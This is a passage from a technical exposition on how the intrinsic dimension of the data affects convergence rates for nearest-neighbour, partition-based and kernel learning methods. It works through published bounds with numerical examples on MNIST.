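
Kpotufe proves the lower bound for Lipschitz targets under a two-sided version of the doubling condition: shrinking any ball by a factor $t$ must reduce its probability by a factor of order $t^d$, neither much more nor much less. His proof replaces Fano's inequality by a separate test at every bump. When $r$ is of order $(L^2n)^{-1/(2+d)}$, the few noisy outputs near a bump leave a constant chance of mistaking it for a dent. The resulting bound is a constant times

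$$L^{2d/(2+d)}\,n^{-2/(2+d)},$$

so for $d = 13$ a target twice as steep raises it by a factor of 3.3.

If the adversary may choose the distribution on $A$ as well as the target, the covering number alone is enough for the argument with bumps to work. The adversary takes $m$ points of $A$ that are pairwise more than $r$ apart and gives each of them probability $1/m$. When the packing number grows like $r^{-d}$, $m$ can be of order $r^{-d}$, so each point has probability of order $r^d$.

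## Nearest neighbours and partitions of the input space

Nearest-neighbour methods store the examples and predict from those close to the new input, rather than searching through a class of functions. Their error therefore depends on how often a close example exists, which a cover of the support bounds directly.

### Empty cells

Take a smallest cover of the support $A$ by balls of radius $\varepsilon$, list the balls in some order, and assign each point of $A$ to the first ball that contains it. This cuts $A$ into at most $N(\varepsilon, A)$ cells of diameter at most $2\varepsilon$. If a cell has probability $p_i$, all $n$ training inputs miss it with probability $(1-p_i)^n$. The chance that a new input lands in a cell without training inputs is therefore

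$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n \le \sum_i p_i e^{-np_i} \le \frac{N(\varepsilon, A)}{en},$$

because $p\,e^{-np}$ is largest at $p = 1/n$.

The unit circle needs 32 cells at radius 0.1, so with 1,000 examples the chance is at most 1.2%. The ten-dimensional cube needs 9,765,625 cells at the same radius in the maximum norm, and the bound stays above 1 until $n$ exceeds 3.6 million.

The bound holds for every distribution on $A$, but for some it is much larger than the actual chance that a new input lands in an empty cell. With 32 equally likely cells and 1,000 examples, that chance is about $10^{-14}$. If 31 of the cells instead have probability 1/1000 each and the last has the rest, it is 1.1%. For inputs spread evenly over the ten-dimensional cube, 69% of new inputs still land in an empty cell when $n = 3.6$ million.

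A low intrinsic dimension helps only at radii that are large enough for the sample size. Suppose $N(\varepsilon, A) = (1/\varepsilon)^{13}$, where the exponent is Nakada and Imaizumi's estimate for MNIST and the constant is set to 1 for illustration. With 60,000 images, the bound is 5% at radius 1/2. At radius 0.1, it would take almost four trillion images to bring the bound below 1.

### From empty cells to a rate

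Let $R$ be the distance from a new input to the nearest training input. If the new input's cell contains a training input, then $R \le 2\varepsilon$, so $P(R > 2\varepsilon) \le N(\varepsilon, A)/(en)$. Suppose that $N(\varepsilon, A) \le C(1/\varepsilon)^d$ with $d > 2$ and that the support has diameter at most 2. Integrating the bound over all radii gives

$$\mathbb E R^2 \le \frac{4d}{d-2}\left(\frac{C}{en}\right)^{2/d}.$$

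(For $d < 2$ the same calculation gives order $1/n$, and at $d = 2$ there is an extra logarithm.)

The simplest predictor copies the output of the nearest training input. For a target with Lipschitz constant $L$, its expected squared error in estimating the target is at most $\sigma^2 + L^2\,\mathbb E R^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $R$ is the distance to the nearest training input. The second term falls like $n^{-2/d}$, but the first stays the same because the copied output includes noise. The test error also includes the noise in the new output, so it tends to $2\sigma^2$.

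Kulkarni and Posner (1995), in *Rates of convergence of nearest neighbor estimation under arbitrary sampling*, stated rates for nearest neighbours in terms of the covering numbers of the support, for inputs in very general metric spaces. For bounded subsets of $\mathbb R^r$ the rate is $n^{-2/r}$. Their main result holds for every sequence of inputs, random or not. The average risk of the nearest-neighbour rule over time tends to twice the average of the lowest achievable risk, and for compact subsets of $\mathbb R^r$ the rate is again $n^{-2/r}$, as the conference version, *Estimation by the nearest neighbor rule under arbitrary sampling* (1994), also states.

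A counting argument shows why covering numbers are enough here. An input is *new* if it is more than $2\varepsilon$ from every earlier input. New inputs are pairwise more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so by the packing inequality any sequence contains at most $N(\varepsilon, A)$ of them. The fraction of new inputs among $n$ is therefore at most $N(\varepsilon, A)/n$, which is the empty-cell bound without the factor $e$. If the inputs are independent draws, the probability that an input is new never increases along the sequence, so the last input is new with probability at most $N(\varepsilon, A)/n$.

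To reduce the noise, $k$-nearest-neighbour regression averages the outputs of the $k$ closest training inputs. Their distances follow from the case $k = 1$. Split the sample into $k$ groups of about $n/k$ and take the nearest input from each group. These are $k$ different inputs, so the sum of their squared distances is at least that of the $k$ nearest. Each group behaves like a sample of size $n/k$, and the error is at most

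$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + c\,L^2\left(\frac kn\right)^{2/d}$$

for some $c$ that depends on $C$ and $d$. The terms balance at $k$ of order $n^{2/(2+d)}$, which gives the rate $n^{-2/(2+d)}$. The number of coordinates doesn't appear anywhere in this argument, not even in the constant, except through $C$ and $L$.

The argument needs $d > 2$. For $d = 1$, the squared distance is of order $k/n$ and the rate is only $n^{-1/2}$, whereas $n^{-2/3}$ is possible when inputs spread evenly over an interval. Some distributions do have this slower rate. If a small cluster far from the other inputs has probability just below $k/n$, it usually contains fewer than $k$ training inputs, so the average for a query there includes outputs from far away. A smaller $k$ would work better for that cluster.

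### Dimension near the query point

Kpotufe analyses the error separately at each query $x$. Write $\mu$ for the distribution of the inputs, and suppose that his local doubling condition holds in some ball $B(x,r)$ with constants $C$ and $d$. For $t < 1$, the ball of radius $tr$ then has probability at least $t^d\mu(B(x,r))/C$, and once this reaches $3k/n$, it contains $k$ training inputs with high probability. Solving for $t$, we find that the $k$-th nearest neighbour is at distance at most

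$$r\left(\frac{3Ck}{n\,\mu(B(x,r))}\right)^{1/d}.$$

The squared error at $x$ is of order $L^2$ times the square of this distance, plus a noise term of order $1/k$ up to logarithms. A good choice of $k$ again gives the rate $n^{-2/(2+d)}$, but $d$ is now the dimension of the data near $x$ only. If half the inputs lie on a curve and the other half on a separate surface, the exponent of $n$ is $-2/3$ for queries on the curve and $-1/2$ for queries on the surface.

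With 60,000 examples, $n^{2/(2+d)}$ is about 1,500 on the curve and 245 on the surface, and it would be about 4 in a region of dimension 13. Cross-validation compares values of $k$ on examples held back from training, which gives a compromise value for the whole dataset. The error at a single query can't be observed reliably, and an estimate of the local dimension would have to be exactly right to give the optimal rate.

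Kpotufe's rule avoids both by looking at distances. As $k$ increases, the distance $r_k(x)$ to the $k$-th neighbour grows and the noise in the average falls. The rule finds the largest $k$ with

$$\frac{\Delta^2\theta}{k} \ge r_k(x)^2,$$

where $\Delta$ is at least the distance from $x$ to the farthest training input and $\theta$, of order $\log n$ or larger, allows for the noise. It then uses $k$ or $k+1$, whichever makes $\theta/k + r_k(x)^2$ smaller. Up to logarithms, this attains $n^{-2/(2+d)}$ at all queries simultaneously without knowing $d$.

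The guarantee covers small balls only when there is a lot of data. The ball $B(x,r)$ must have probability above $6C_0n^{-1/3}$, where $C_0 \ge 1$ is a common upper bound on the constants $C$. With 60,000 examples, the ball must contain at least 15% of all inputs. On the coiled wire with 50 turns, a ball too small to reach the next turn contains about 0.03% of the wire. The theorem therefore gives the one-dimensional rate there only from about seven trillion examples.

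The number of coordinates also returns. Kpotufe's theorem for a fixed $k$ requires

$$k \ge V\ln(2n) + \ln(8/\delta),$$

where $V$ is the VC dimension of balls, the largest number of points from which balls can pick out every possible subset. In $\mathbb R^D$ it is $D+1$. With MNIST's 784 coordinates, 60,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, this value would require averaging over more than 9,000 neighbours. If the support lies in a $d$-dimensional linear subspace, $V$ is only $d+1$, but a curved support offers no such general reduction.

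*Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (Jiang, 2019) bounds the largest error over all queries on a manifold. For targets of smoothness $\beta \le 1$, the square of this error falls like $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ up to logarithms. The inputs must have a density bounded away from zero on the manifold, since otherwise some query might have no neighbours nearby. The theorem also requires $k \ge 256\,D\log^2(4/\delta)\log n$, which for the MNIST figures is about 42 million neighbours. Both theorems have this dependence on $D$ because their guarantees hold for all queries at once, whereas the bound above on the average error does not need it.

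Averaging neighbouring outputs makes little use of smoothness beyond the Lipschitz condition. Peter Bickel and Bo Li showed in 2007 that local polynomial regression can reach the optimal rate for smoother targets on an unknown manifold. The method works in the original coordinates, without first finding the manifold.

The linear case shows how this is possible. A linear function of all $D$ coordinates, fitted to the $k$ nearest neighbours of a query, has $D+1$ coefficients, so the noise adds at most $(D+1)\sigma^2/k$ to the average squared error over these neighbours, whatever the shape of the support. For a target with $\beta = 2$, a linear function can approximate the target within distance $\rho$ of the query up to a squared error of order $\rho^4$, and the $k$ neighbours lie within a distance of order $(k/n)^{1/d}$. Choosing $k$ to balance the two errors gives a rate of $n^{-4/(4+d)}$,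 whose exponent depends only on $d$, although the prefactor still grows with $D$.

Banerjee and Sarkar (2026), in *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive*, replace the polynomial with a small neural network trained separately on the $k$ nearest neighbours of each query. They increase $k$ for as long as the prediction stays statistically indistinguishable from those of smaller neighbourhoods. For targets of smoothness $\beta \le 1$ on a $d$-dimensional manifold, they state a rate of $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ at each query, up to logarithms. Plain averages already achieve this rate for such targets, so any evidence that the networks do better has to come from experiments.

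In one of these tests, the target oscillates rapidly near zero and slowly elsewhere. With 1,000 examples, the best local networks had a median squared error of 0.003, compared with 0.023 for one network trained on all the data. The test has a single input coordinate, so it shows the effect of uneven smoothness, not dimension. The paper also reports that local networks do worse than local averages where the target has little structure at the scale the data can resolve.

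### Classification

When outputs are 0 or 1, the target is $f_0(x) = P(Y = 1 \mid X = x)$, and the best possible classifier predicts 1 where $f_0(x) \ge 1/2$. The $k$-nearest-neighbour classifier takes a majority vote. Where $f_0$ is 0.9, the vote will almost certainly be right even if the estimate of $f_0$ is poor. *Rates of convergence for nearest neighbor classification*, by Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, therefore analyses only the inputs near the boundary $f_0 = 1/2$.

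They measure smoothness by probability instead of distance. The average of $f_0$ over a ball around $x$ may differ from $f_0(x)$ by at most $L$ times the ball's probability to the power $\alpha$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the chance that the vote disagrees with the best classifier on a new input is then at most $\delta$ plus the probability of the band

$$\left|f_0(x) - \tfrac12\right| \le \sqrt{\frac1k\ln\frac2\delta} + L\left(\frac{k}{2n}\right)^\alpha.$$

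They also prove a lower bound of a similar form for every distribution in the class, not only for the worst one.

The intrinsic dimension is part of $\alpha$. If $f_0$ is Lipschitz and every ball of radius $r$ around a point of the support has probability at least $c\,r^d$, then $\alpha = 1/d$, and the best $k$ is again of order $n^{2/(2+d)}$. Suppose further that $f_0$ is within $t$ of 1/2 with probability at most a constant times $t^m$. The *excess risk*, the difference in error rate between the vote and the best classifier, then falls like

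$$n^{-(m+1)/(2+d)}.$$

For $d = 13$, halving this bound takes about 33,000 times as many examples if $m = 0$, 180 times if $m = 1$, and 13 times if $m = 3$. So a classifier can improve quickly with more data because the classes are well separated, even if its inputs do not have an especially low dimension.

### Any predictor whose loss varies little within a cell

Partitions can also bound the gap between training and test error for predictors that don't use neighbours at all. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, cut the space of examples $(x, y)$ into $K$ cells before seeing the data. They call a learning algorithm *robust* if, whenever a training example and another possible example share a cell, the learned predictor's losses on the two differ by at most $v$. For losses between 0 and $M$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

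$$|\text{test error} - \text{training error}| \le v + M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The proof compares each cell's probability $p_i$ with the fraction $\hat p_i$ of training examples in it:

1. The sum $\sum_i |\hat p_i - p_i|$ is twice the largest value of $\hat p(U) - p(U)$ over all unions $U$ of cells. There are $2^K$ unions. For each of them, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that twice this difference exceeds $\lambda$ by $e^{-n\lambda^2/2}$. A union bound then shows that the sum is at most the square root above, with probability at least $1 - \delta$.
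2. The test error is the sum over cells of $p_i$ times the average loss in the cell. Replacing every $p_i$ with $\hat p_i$ changes it by at most $M$ times the sum from step 1.
3. Each training example's loss is within $v$ of the average loss in its cell, so the result of step 2 is within $v$ of the training error.

The union bound in step 1 is over sets of cells, not predictors, so the theorem doesn't require a class of functions and the learner may use any procedure.

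Now suppose the learned predictor has Lipschitz constant $L$ on the support and values in $[0,1]$, and there are $q$ possible outputs, also in $[0,1]$. Using a cover of the support for each output gives $K = q\,N(\varepsilon, A)$ cells. Within a cell the prediction changes by at most $2L\varepsilon$ and its squared error by at most $4L\varepsilon$, so the gap is at most

$$4L\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{2q\,N(\varepsilon, A)\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

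If $N(\varepsilon, A)$ grows like $\varepsilon^{-d}$, the best radius is of order $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, and so is the gap. With real-valued outputs, the partition also has to divide the range of $y$, which adds one to $d$. A single net of Lipschitz functions gives the same exponent, $1/(d+2)$, but chaining improved the exponent for Lipschitz functions to $1/d$. For two labels on the ten-dimensional cube at radius 0.1, the square-root term falls below 1 only with about 27 million examples or more.

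Here $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the predictor that the learner found, and Xu and Mannor give a version in which the number of cells may depend on the data. They show that if the absolute weights into each unit of a neural network sum to at most $a$, and the activation functions have Lipschitz constant 1, then the network's Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm is at most $a^J$ after $J$ layers, whatever their width. For ten layers with $a = 2$, this limit is 1,024. If $L$ is that large, keeping $v$ fixed takes a radius about a thousand times smaller than for $L = 1$, and in 13 dimensions about $10^{39}$ times as many cells. In the bound for predictors with finitely many parameters, the Lipschitz constant appeared only inside a logarithm.

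A classifier with a margin gives a different rate. If the predicted label doesn't change within distance $\gamma$ of any training input, two labels require $K = 2N(\gamma/2, A)$ cells and $v$ is zero. For a fixed $\gamma$, the bound on the gap falls like $n^{-1/2}$, and the dimension affects only the constant, which contains $\sqrt{N(\gamma/2, A)}$. With $N(\varepsilon, A) = (1/\varepsilon)^{13}$ and 60,000 examples, the bound is about 0.6 for $\gamma = 1$ and far above 1 for $\gamma = 0.2$.

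### More cells than examples

Someone who doesn't know the support has to partition the whole cube. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2022) treats the resulting number of cells as the method's main weakness. Cutting each of MNIST's 784 coordinates into ten intervals gives $10^{784}$ cells, which makes the bound useless. Xu and Mannor had suggested partitions that adapt to the sample, but their proof needs a fixed partition.

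For the worst distribution the factor $\sqrt K$ is unavoidable. Kawaguchi and colleagues replace it with a quantity that the learner can observe, the number $T$ of cells that contain at least one training example. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the test error exceeds the training error by at most

$$v + M\left((\sqrt2+1)\sqrt{\frac{T\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{2T\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}\right),$$

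where $M$ is now the largest loss of the learned predictor alone. The difficulty in the proof is the total probability of the empty cells, of which there may be $10^{784}$. But the fractions $\hat p_i$ of the occupied cells add up to 1, so

$$\sum_{\text{empty}} p_i = 1 - \sum_{\text{occupied}} p_i = \sum_{\text{occupied}} (\hat p_i - p_i).$$

It is therefore enough to control the deviations in the $T$ occupied cells. The total number of cells enters only through a union bound, so the dependence on it is logarithmic.

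If the inputs lie in a thin set, $T$ can't exceed the number of cells that meet this set. When $T$ is about $N(\varepsilon, A)$, the learner benefits from a low intrinsic dimension without knowing the support. With a grid, however, $T$ can be much larger. For example, suppose a picture fades from black to white, with each pixel running up to 0.05 ahead of or behind the average brightness and no two pixels in step. Ten balls of radius 0.1 in the maximum norm cover this curve of images. But every pixel crosses nine cell walls, and no two crossings happen at the same moment, so the curve passes through 7,057 cells of side 0.1. A large sample would occupy nearly all of them.

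In experiments on seven image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), $T$ was far smaller than $K$ each time. For the grid on the original pixels, this was guaranteed, because any 60,000 images occupy at most 60,000 cells, even if they are random noise. The full bound on MNIST, with losses up to 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, is below 1 only if $T \le 3$. Three cells can't contain all ten kinds of digits, because two images in the same cell differ by at most 0.1 in every pixel.

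Kawaguchi and colleagues also reduce $K$ itself. One method computes three random weighted averages of the pixels and divides the range of each into ten. This gives 1,000 cells, of which the real datasets occupy fewer than 30. With 60,000 examples and losses up to 1, the square-root term in the older bound is 0.15, and the new expression is smaller only if $T \le 20$. A small $T$ isn't evidence of low-dimensional data here, because all the weights are positive. Each average is therefore close to the overall brightness of the image, and even static would occupy only about eight cells. Images of different digits can easily share a cell, and then $v$ may be as large as the maximum loss. The experiments don't evaluate $v$, because it is the same in both bounds.

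They also partition the inputs by using unlabelled images as centres and assigning every input to the nearest one. This is closer to a cover of the support, and the theorem allows it because the partition doesn't depend on the labelled sample. For MNIST they keep 5,000 labelled images and use the other 55,000 as centres. Leaving out $v$, the bound is then below 1 only if the labelled images fall into at most 36 of the 55,000 cells.

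*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026) uses a partition to derive a bound of order $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, up to logarithms, on the generalization gap for networks of any size. The proof contains an error. PAC-Bayes bounds grow with the relative entropy between two probability distributions over predictors, one fixed before training and one that depends on the data. The paper correctly bounds this by the relative entropy between two distributions over possible data distributions, but then computes that second relative entropy only from the probabilities of the cells. Ignoring everything inside the cells cannot increase a relative entropy, so the calculation gives a lower bound where the theorem needs an upper bound.

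With a single cell, the computed value is zero. For 60,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the theorem would imply that every learner's test error is within one percentage point of its training error, even if the learner memorises the sample. If the prior has no atoms, as with the uniform prior in the experiments, the true relative entropy between the distributions over data is infinite, so correcting this step leaves no bound.

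## Kernel methods

A kernel method predicts from a new input's similarity to the stored examples, much as nearest neighbours do, but it also selects its predictor from a class of functions. The method's error depends on how large that class is when its functions are restricted to the support of the data distribution.

A *kernel* is a symmetric function $k(x,z)$ of two inputs for which the sum $\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j k(x_i,x_j)$ is never negative, whatever the inputs $x_i$ and the numbers $a_i$. The best-known example is the Gaussian kernel,

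$$k(x,z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-z\|^2}{h^2}\right).$$

The kernel equals 1 when its two inputs coincide and is practically zero once the distance between them is several times the *bandwidth* $h$.

Every kernel $k$ generates a space of functions called its *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*. The space contains the finite sums $f = \sum_i a_i k(x_i,\cdot)$, with squared norm $\|f\|_k^2 = \sum_{i,j} a_i a_j k(x_i,x_j)$, and the limits of such sums. The value $f(x)$ is the inner product of $f$ with the function $k(x,\cdot)$. For the Gaussian kernel, functions that oscillate strongly over distances much shorter than $h$ have a very large norm.

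Regularised regression looks for the function in this space that minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(X_i) - Y_i\big)^2 + \lambda\|f\|_k^2.$$

The penalty, with strength $\lambda > 0$, discourages functions that fit the noise. Although the space is usually infinite-dimensional, the minimiser is always a weighted sum of the $n$ functions $k(X_i,\cdot)$, so we can find it by solving $n$ linear equations.

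### A smooth kernel on a small set

Functions that agree on the support $A$ have the same error, so although the Gaussian kernel's formula does not depend on $A$, we only need the size of the unit ball of its function space after restricting the functions to $A$. We write $\mathcal B_h(A)$ for this restricted class and measure the distance between two functions by their largest difference on $A$.

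Hamm and Steinwart (2021), in *Adaptive Learning Rates for Support Vector Machines Working on Data with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, bound its metric entropy by cutting $A$ into $N_\infty(h, A)$ cells, each inside a cube of side $2h$. Restricting a function to a cell can't increase its norm. Moving the cube changes nothing, because the kernel depends only on distances, and magnifying it by $1/h$ turns the bandwidth into 1. The same cover of functions on the cube $[-1,1]^D$ therefore works for every cell. Combining the covers of all cells multiplies their sizes, so the entropies add:

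$$\log N(\eta, \mathcal B_h(A)) \le N_\infty(h, A)\,\log N\big(\eta, \mathcal B_1([-1,1]^D)\big) \le K_D\,N_\infty(h, A)\,\log^{D+1}\frac2\eta$$

for $\eta \le 1$, where $K_D$ depends only on $D$.

The logarithm comes from the smoothness of the kernel. On a cube about as wide as the bandwidth, every function in the unit ball is within $\eta$ of some polynomial of degree about $\log(1/\eta)$, which has on the order of $\log^D(1/\eta)$ coefficients. For a curve of length 100 and $h = 0.1$, the entropy is at most 500 times that of a single cell. For the full 784-dimensional cube, the factor in the same bound is about $10^{548}$.

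### Rates for the Gaussian kernel

Hamm and Steinwart assume that $N_\infty(\varepsilon, A) \le C\varepsilon^{-d}$ for all radii below 1 and that the outputs are bounded. The target must have smoothness $\beta$ in a neighbourhood of the support, including points off the support, but $\beta$ can be any positive number. If $\lambda$ is a fixed power of $1/n$ and we clip predictions to the range of the outputs, the squared error is, with high probability, at most a constant times

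$$\lambda h^{-D} + h^{2\beta} + \frac{h^{-d}\log^{D+1} n}{n}.$$

The first term is the penalty on a function that approximates the target, and the second is that function's squared error. The third is the class's entropy divided by the sample size, as in the fast-rate argument. With $h = n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$ and a small enough $\lambda$, the rate is $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ up to the logarithmic factor.

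For images with $D = 784$ and $n = 60{,}000$, that factor, $\log^{D+1} n$, is about $10^{817}$. If the support lies in a smooth compact $d$-dimensional manifold, Hamm and Steinwart can replace the power $D+1$ by $d+1$, but for $d = 13$ the factor is still about $4 \times 10^{14}$. The theorem therefore explains the exponent but gives no useful bound on the error at this sample size.

The required $\lambda$ is also unrealistically small. It must be at most $n^{-(2\beta+D)/(2\beta+d)}$, which is about $10^{-250}$ for a Lipschitz target, $d = 13$ and the $n$ and $D$ of MNIST. Adding such a penalty to the linear equations has no effect in ordinary computer arithmetic. The bound on $\lambda$ is this small because of the factor $h^{-D}$ in the first term, which appears when the proof approximates the target by smoothing it over the whole surrounding space.

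For whole-number $d$, the rate is optimal up to logarithms, because the inputs may fill a $d$-dimensional face of the cube, where Stone's theorem applies. Hamm and Steinwart conjecture that the rate is also optimal for fractional $d$. The earlier bumps-and-dents argument confirms this if the packing number grows like $r^{-d}$ and the adversary also chooses the distribution.

The best bandwidth depends on $d$ and $\beta$, which are unknown. Hamm and Steinwart train on half of the examples with every pair $(h, \lambda)$ from a grid, then keep the pair with the lowest error on the other half. The grid contains bandwidths $n^{-a}$ with exponents $a$ spaced about $2/\log n$ apart, so some bandwidth is within a factor of $e$ of the best one, and this difference changes only the prefactor. For 60,000 examples, about six bandwidths are enough. Choosing among all pairs adds a term of order $(\log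 n)/n$ at most, so for every $d \ge 1$ and every $\beta$ the procedure attains the same rate as the best bandwidth. In theory, a single value $\lambda = n^{-D}$ would also work.

For classification with labels $-1$ and 1, they replace the squared error by the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - Yf(X))$, which gives the *support vector machine*. Here they don't assume that $f_0$, the probability of label 1, is smooth. They keep the exponent $m$ from the nearest-neighbour analysis, which measures how rarely $f_0$ is close to 1/2. They also assume that the average of $|2f_0(X) - 1|$, counting only inputs within distance $t$ of the region where the other label is more likely, is at most of order $t^\kappa$. Up to logarithms, the excess risk then falls like

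$$n^{-\kappa(m+1)/(\kappa(m+2) + d(m+1))}.$$

If $f_0$ is Lipschitz, we can take $\kappa = m+1$, and the rate is $n^{-(m+1)/(m+2+d)}$. This is slower than the nearest-neighbour rate $n^{-(m+1)/(2+d)}$ when $m > 0$, but the nearest-neighbour result needed a lower bound on the probability of small balls. If the two regions are a positive distance apart, $\kappa$ can be arbitrarily large, and the exponent approaches $(m+1)/(m+2)$ in any dimension.

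### Gaussian processes on manifolds

A *Gaussian process* is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution, with covariances given by a kernel. Bayesian regression uses it as a prior for the target and updates it with the data. For a fixed bandwidth and Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the mean of the updated distribution is the solution of regularised regression with $\lambda = \sigma^2/n$.

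In *Bayesian Manifold Regression*, Yang and Dunson (2013) proved that this method attains the rate $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ for the squared error, up to logarithmic factors, when the inputs lie on an unknown compact $d$-dimensional manifold. Their result covers smoothness only up to $\beta = 2$, and less if the manifold is not smooth enough. Their proof approximates the target by averaging it along the manifold with Gaussian weights of width $h$. The weights use straight-line distances, which are slightly shorter than distances along a curved manifold. This difference and the curvature's effect on volume cause an error of order $h^2$, however smooth the target is.

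Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024) remove this limit in *Adaptive Bayesian Regression on Data with Low Intrinsic Dimensionality* with correction terms that cancel the errors of order $h^2$, $h^4$ and so on. They get the rate for every $\beta > 0$ on smooth manifolds without boundary. The squared norm of the approximating function is only of order $h^{-d}$ because the averaging runs over the manifold. Using this function in Hamm and Steinwart's general inequality would allow $\lambda = 1/n$ in place of $10^{-250}$.

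Yang and Dunson's prior for the bandwidth depends on $d$. If a user sets it to some $d' > d$, the guaranteed rate slows to $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d')}$, so using the number of pixels as $d'$ brings back the curse of dimensionality. They therefore estimate $d$ from nearest-neighbour distances or choose it by validation. Tang and colleagues instead use the average kernel value over pairs of training inputs. This average shrinks like $h^d$ for small bandwidths $h$, so they don't need to estimate $d$ separately.

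Both groups tested their methods on 72 photographs of a toy cat on a turntable, each with 16,384 pixels. The images lie on a closed curve, and the target is the cosine of the rotation angle. The root-mean-square error of Tang and colleagues' method fell from 0.190 with 18 training images to 0.077 with 54, so its squared error fell by a factor of about six. But the squared error of the lasso, a linear method, started higher and fell by a factor of seven over the same range. The experiment shows that the Gaussian process predicts better from few images, but it can't confirm the exponent.

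### Distances that the kernel induces

These proofs rely on the extreme smoothness of the Gaussian kernel. The Laplace kernel, $\exp(-\|x-z\|)$, has a sharp peak at $x = z$, and a few polynomial coefficients per cell can't describe its functions. Takhanov (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensions of Data in Kernel Learning*, gives a bound for any continuous kernel on a compact set. It measures the distance between inputs by

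$$\varrho(x,z) = \|k(x,\cdot) - k(z,\cdot)\|_k = \sqrt{k(x,x) + k(z,z) - 2k(x,z)}.$$

No function in the unit ball changes by more than $\varrho(x,z)$ between $x$ and $z$. Let $d_\varrho$ be the Minkowski dimension of $A$ with respect to $\varrho$. For the Gaussian kernel, $\varrho$ is nearly proportional to Euclidean distance at short range, so $d_\varrho = d$. For the Laplace kernel, $\varrho$ is about $\sqrt{2\|x-z\|}$ at short range, so halving a radius in $\varrho$ quarters the Euclidean radius, and $d_\varrho = 2d$.

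The *effective dimension* $d_K$ also takes into account how well a few functions can approximate the rest. The Kolmogorov width $w_m$ is the smallest distance within which some $m$-dimensional subspace $L$ approximates all the functions $k(x,\cdot)$ with $x$ in $A$:

$$w_m = \inf_{\dim L = m}\ \sup_{x\in A}\ \inf_{g\in L}\|k(x,\cdot) - g\|_k, \qquad d_K = \limsup_{m\to\infty}\frac{\log m}{\log(1/w_m)}.$$

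Projecting any function in the unit ball onto a best subspace changes its values on $A$ by at most $w_m$.

The effective dimension $d_K$ is never larger than $d_\varrho$. If $m$ balls of radius $\varepsilon$ in the distance $\varrho$ cover $A$, the kernel functions at their centres span a subspace of dimension at most $m$, and $k(x,\cdot)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of this subspace for every $x \in A$. On the unit sphere in $\mathbb R^D$, a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth above $\sqrt{2/D}$ has $d_\varrho = D-1$ but $d_K = 0$, because its widths shrink faster than any power of $1/m$.

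Takhanov's learner minimises the training error over the unit ball, without a penalty. With high probability, its excess error over the best function in the ball is of order

$$n^{-(2+d_K)/(2+2d_K)},$$

up to an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. To see where this comes from, keep the $m$ directions in which functions in the ball vary most. Fitting $m$ coefficients to noisy data costs about $m/n$. Along the next direction, functions vary by about $m^{-1-2/d_K}$ in mean square for the worst distribution on $A$. Setting the two equal gives the rate. The theorem's constant is 1,995 before a factor for the loss. With outputs between $-1$ and 1 and $d_K = 26$, the bound falls below 1 only at about 30 million examples.

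For the Laplace kernel, $d_K \le 2d$, so the rate is at least as good as $n^{-(1+d)/(1+2d)}$ on any set of dimension $d$. This guarantee for rough kernels depends on the intrinsic dimension, but only weakly. The exponent is 0.519 for $d = 13$ and 0.500 for $d = 784$, so halving the bound takes 3.8 times as many examples in the first case and 4.0 times in the second.

The dimension matters more for how smooth the target must be. Functions in the Laplace kernel's space on the full cube have, in a mean-square sense, $(D+1)/2$ derivatives, or 392.5 for MNIST. On a smooth $d$-dimensional manifold the number is $(d+1)/2$, which is 7 for $d = 13$. (Putting $\beta = (d+1)/2$ into $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ gives Takhanov's rate.) If the target is outside the unit ball, the bound still holds, but the target's distance from the ball remains as an error that more data does not reduce. The same applies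 to the nearly $1/n$ rate for a Gaussian kernel with fixed bandwidth. Hamm and Steinwart handle rougher targets by shrinking the bandwidth as $n$ grows, which makes their rate depend on $d$.

| Result | Support | Assumption on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Hamm and Steinwart | any set with $N_\infty(\varepsilon, A) \le C\varepsilon^{-d}$ | smoothness $\beta > 0$ in a neighbourhood of the support |
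| Yang and Dunson | compact manifold | smoothness $\beta \le 2$ on the manifold |
| Tang and colleagues | smooth compact manifold without boundary | any smoothness $\beta > 0$ on the manifold |
| Takhanov | any compact set | none for the excess error; in the unit ball if the bound is to cover the full error |

Takhanov tested the rate on spheres of dimension 1, 2 and 3, with a target of zero, so the outputs were pure noise. The predicted exponents for the Laplace kernel are 0.67, 0.60 and 0.57, and the measured slopes were close to these. The runs tested only how quickly the method stops fitting noise.

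### The Laplace kernel on fractals

Takhanov proves that $d_K = d_\varrho$ for the Laplace kernel and sufficiently rough Matérn kernels on spheres and on regular sets with positive volume. To test whether this extends to fractals, Takhanov estimates the widths with a greedy algorithm. Each step adds the input whose kernel function is farthest from the span of the kernel functions already chosen. That distance is an upper bound on the width, apart from an error from searching only a finite sample. Takhanov then estimates $d_K$ from the slope of a line fitted to the results on logarithmic axes.

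| Set | $d_\varrho$ | Estimated $d_K$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cantor set | 1.26 | 1.24 |
| Graph of a Weierstrass function | 3.00 | 2.71 |
| Sierpiński carpet | 3.79 | 3.29 |
| Menger sponge | 5.45 | 4.25 |
| Lorenz attractor | 4.12 | 3.28 |

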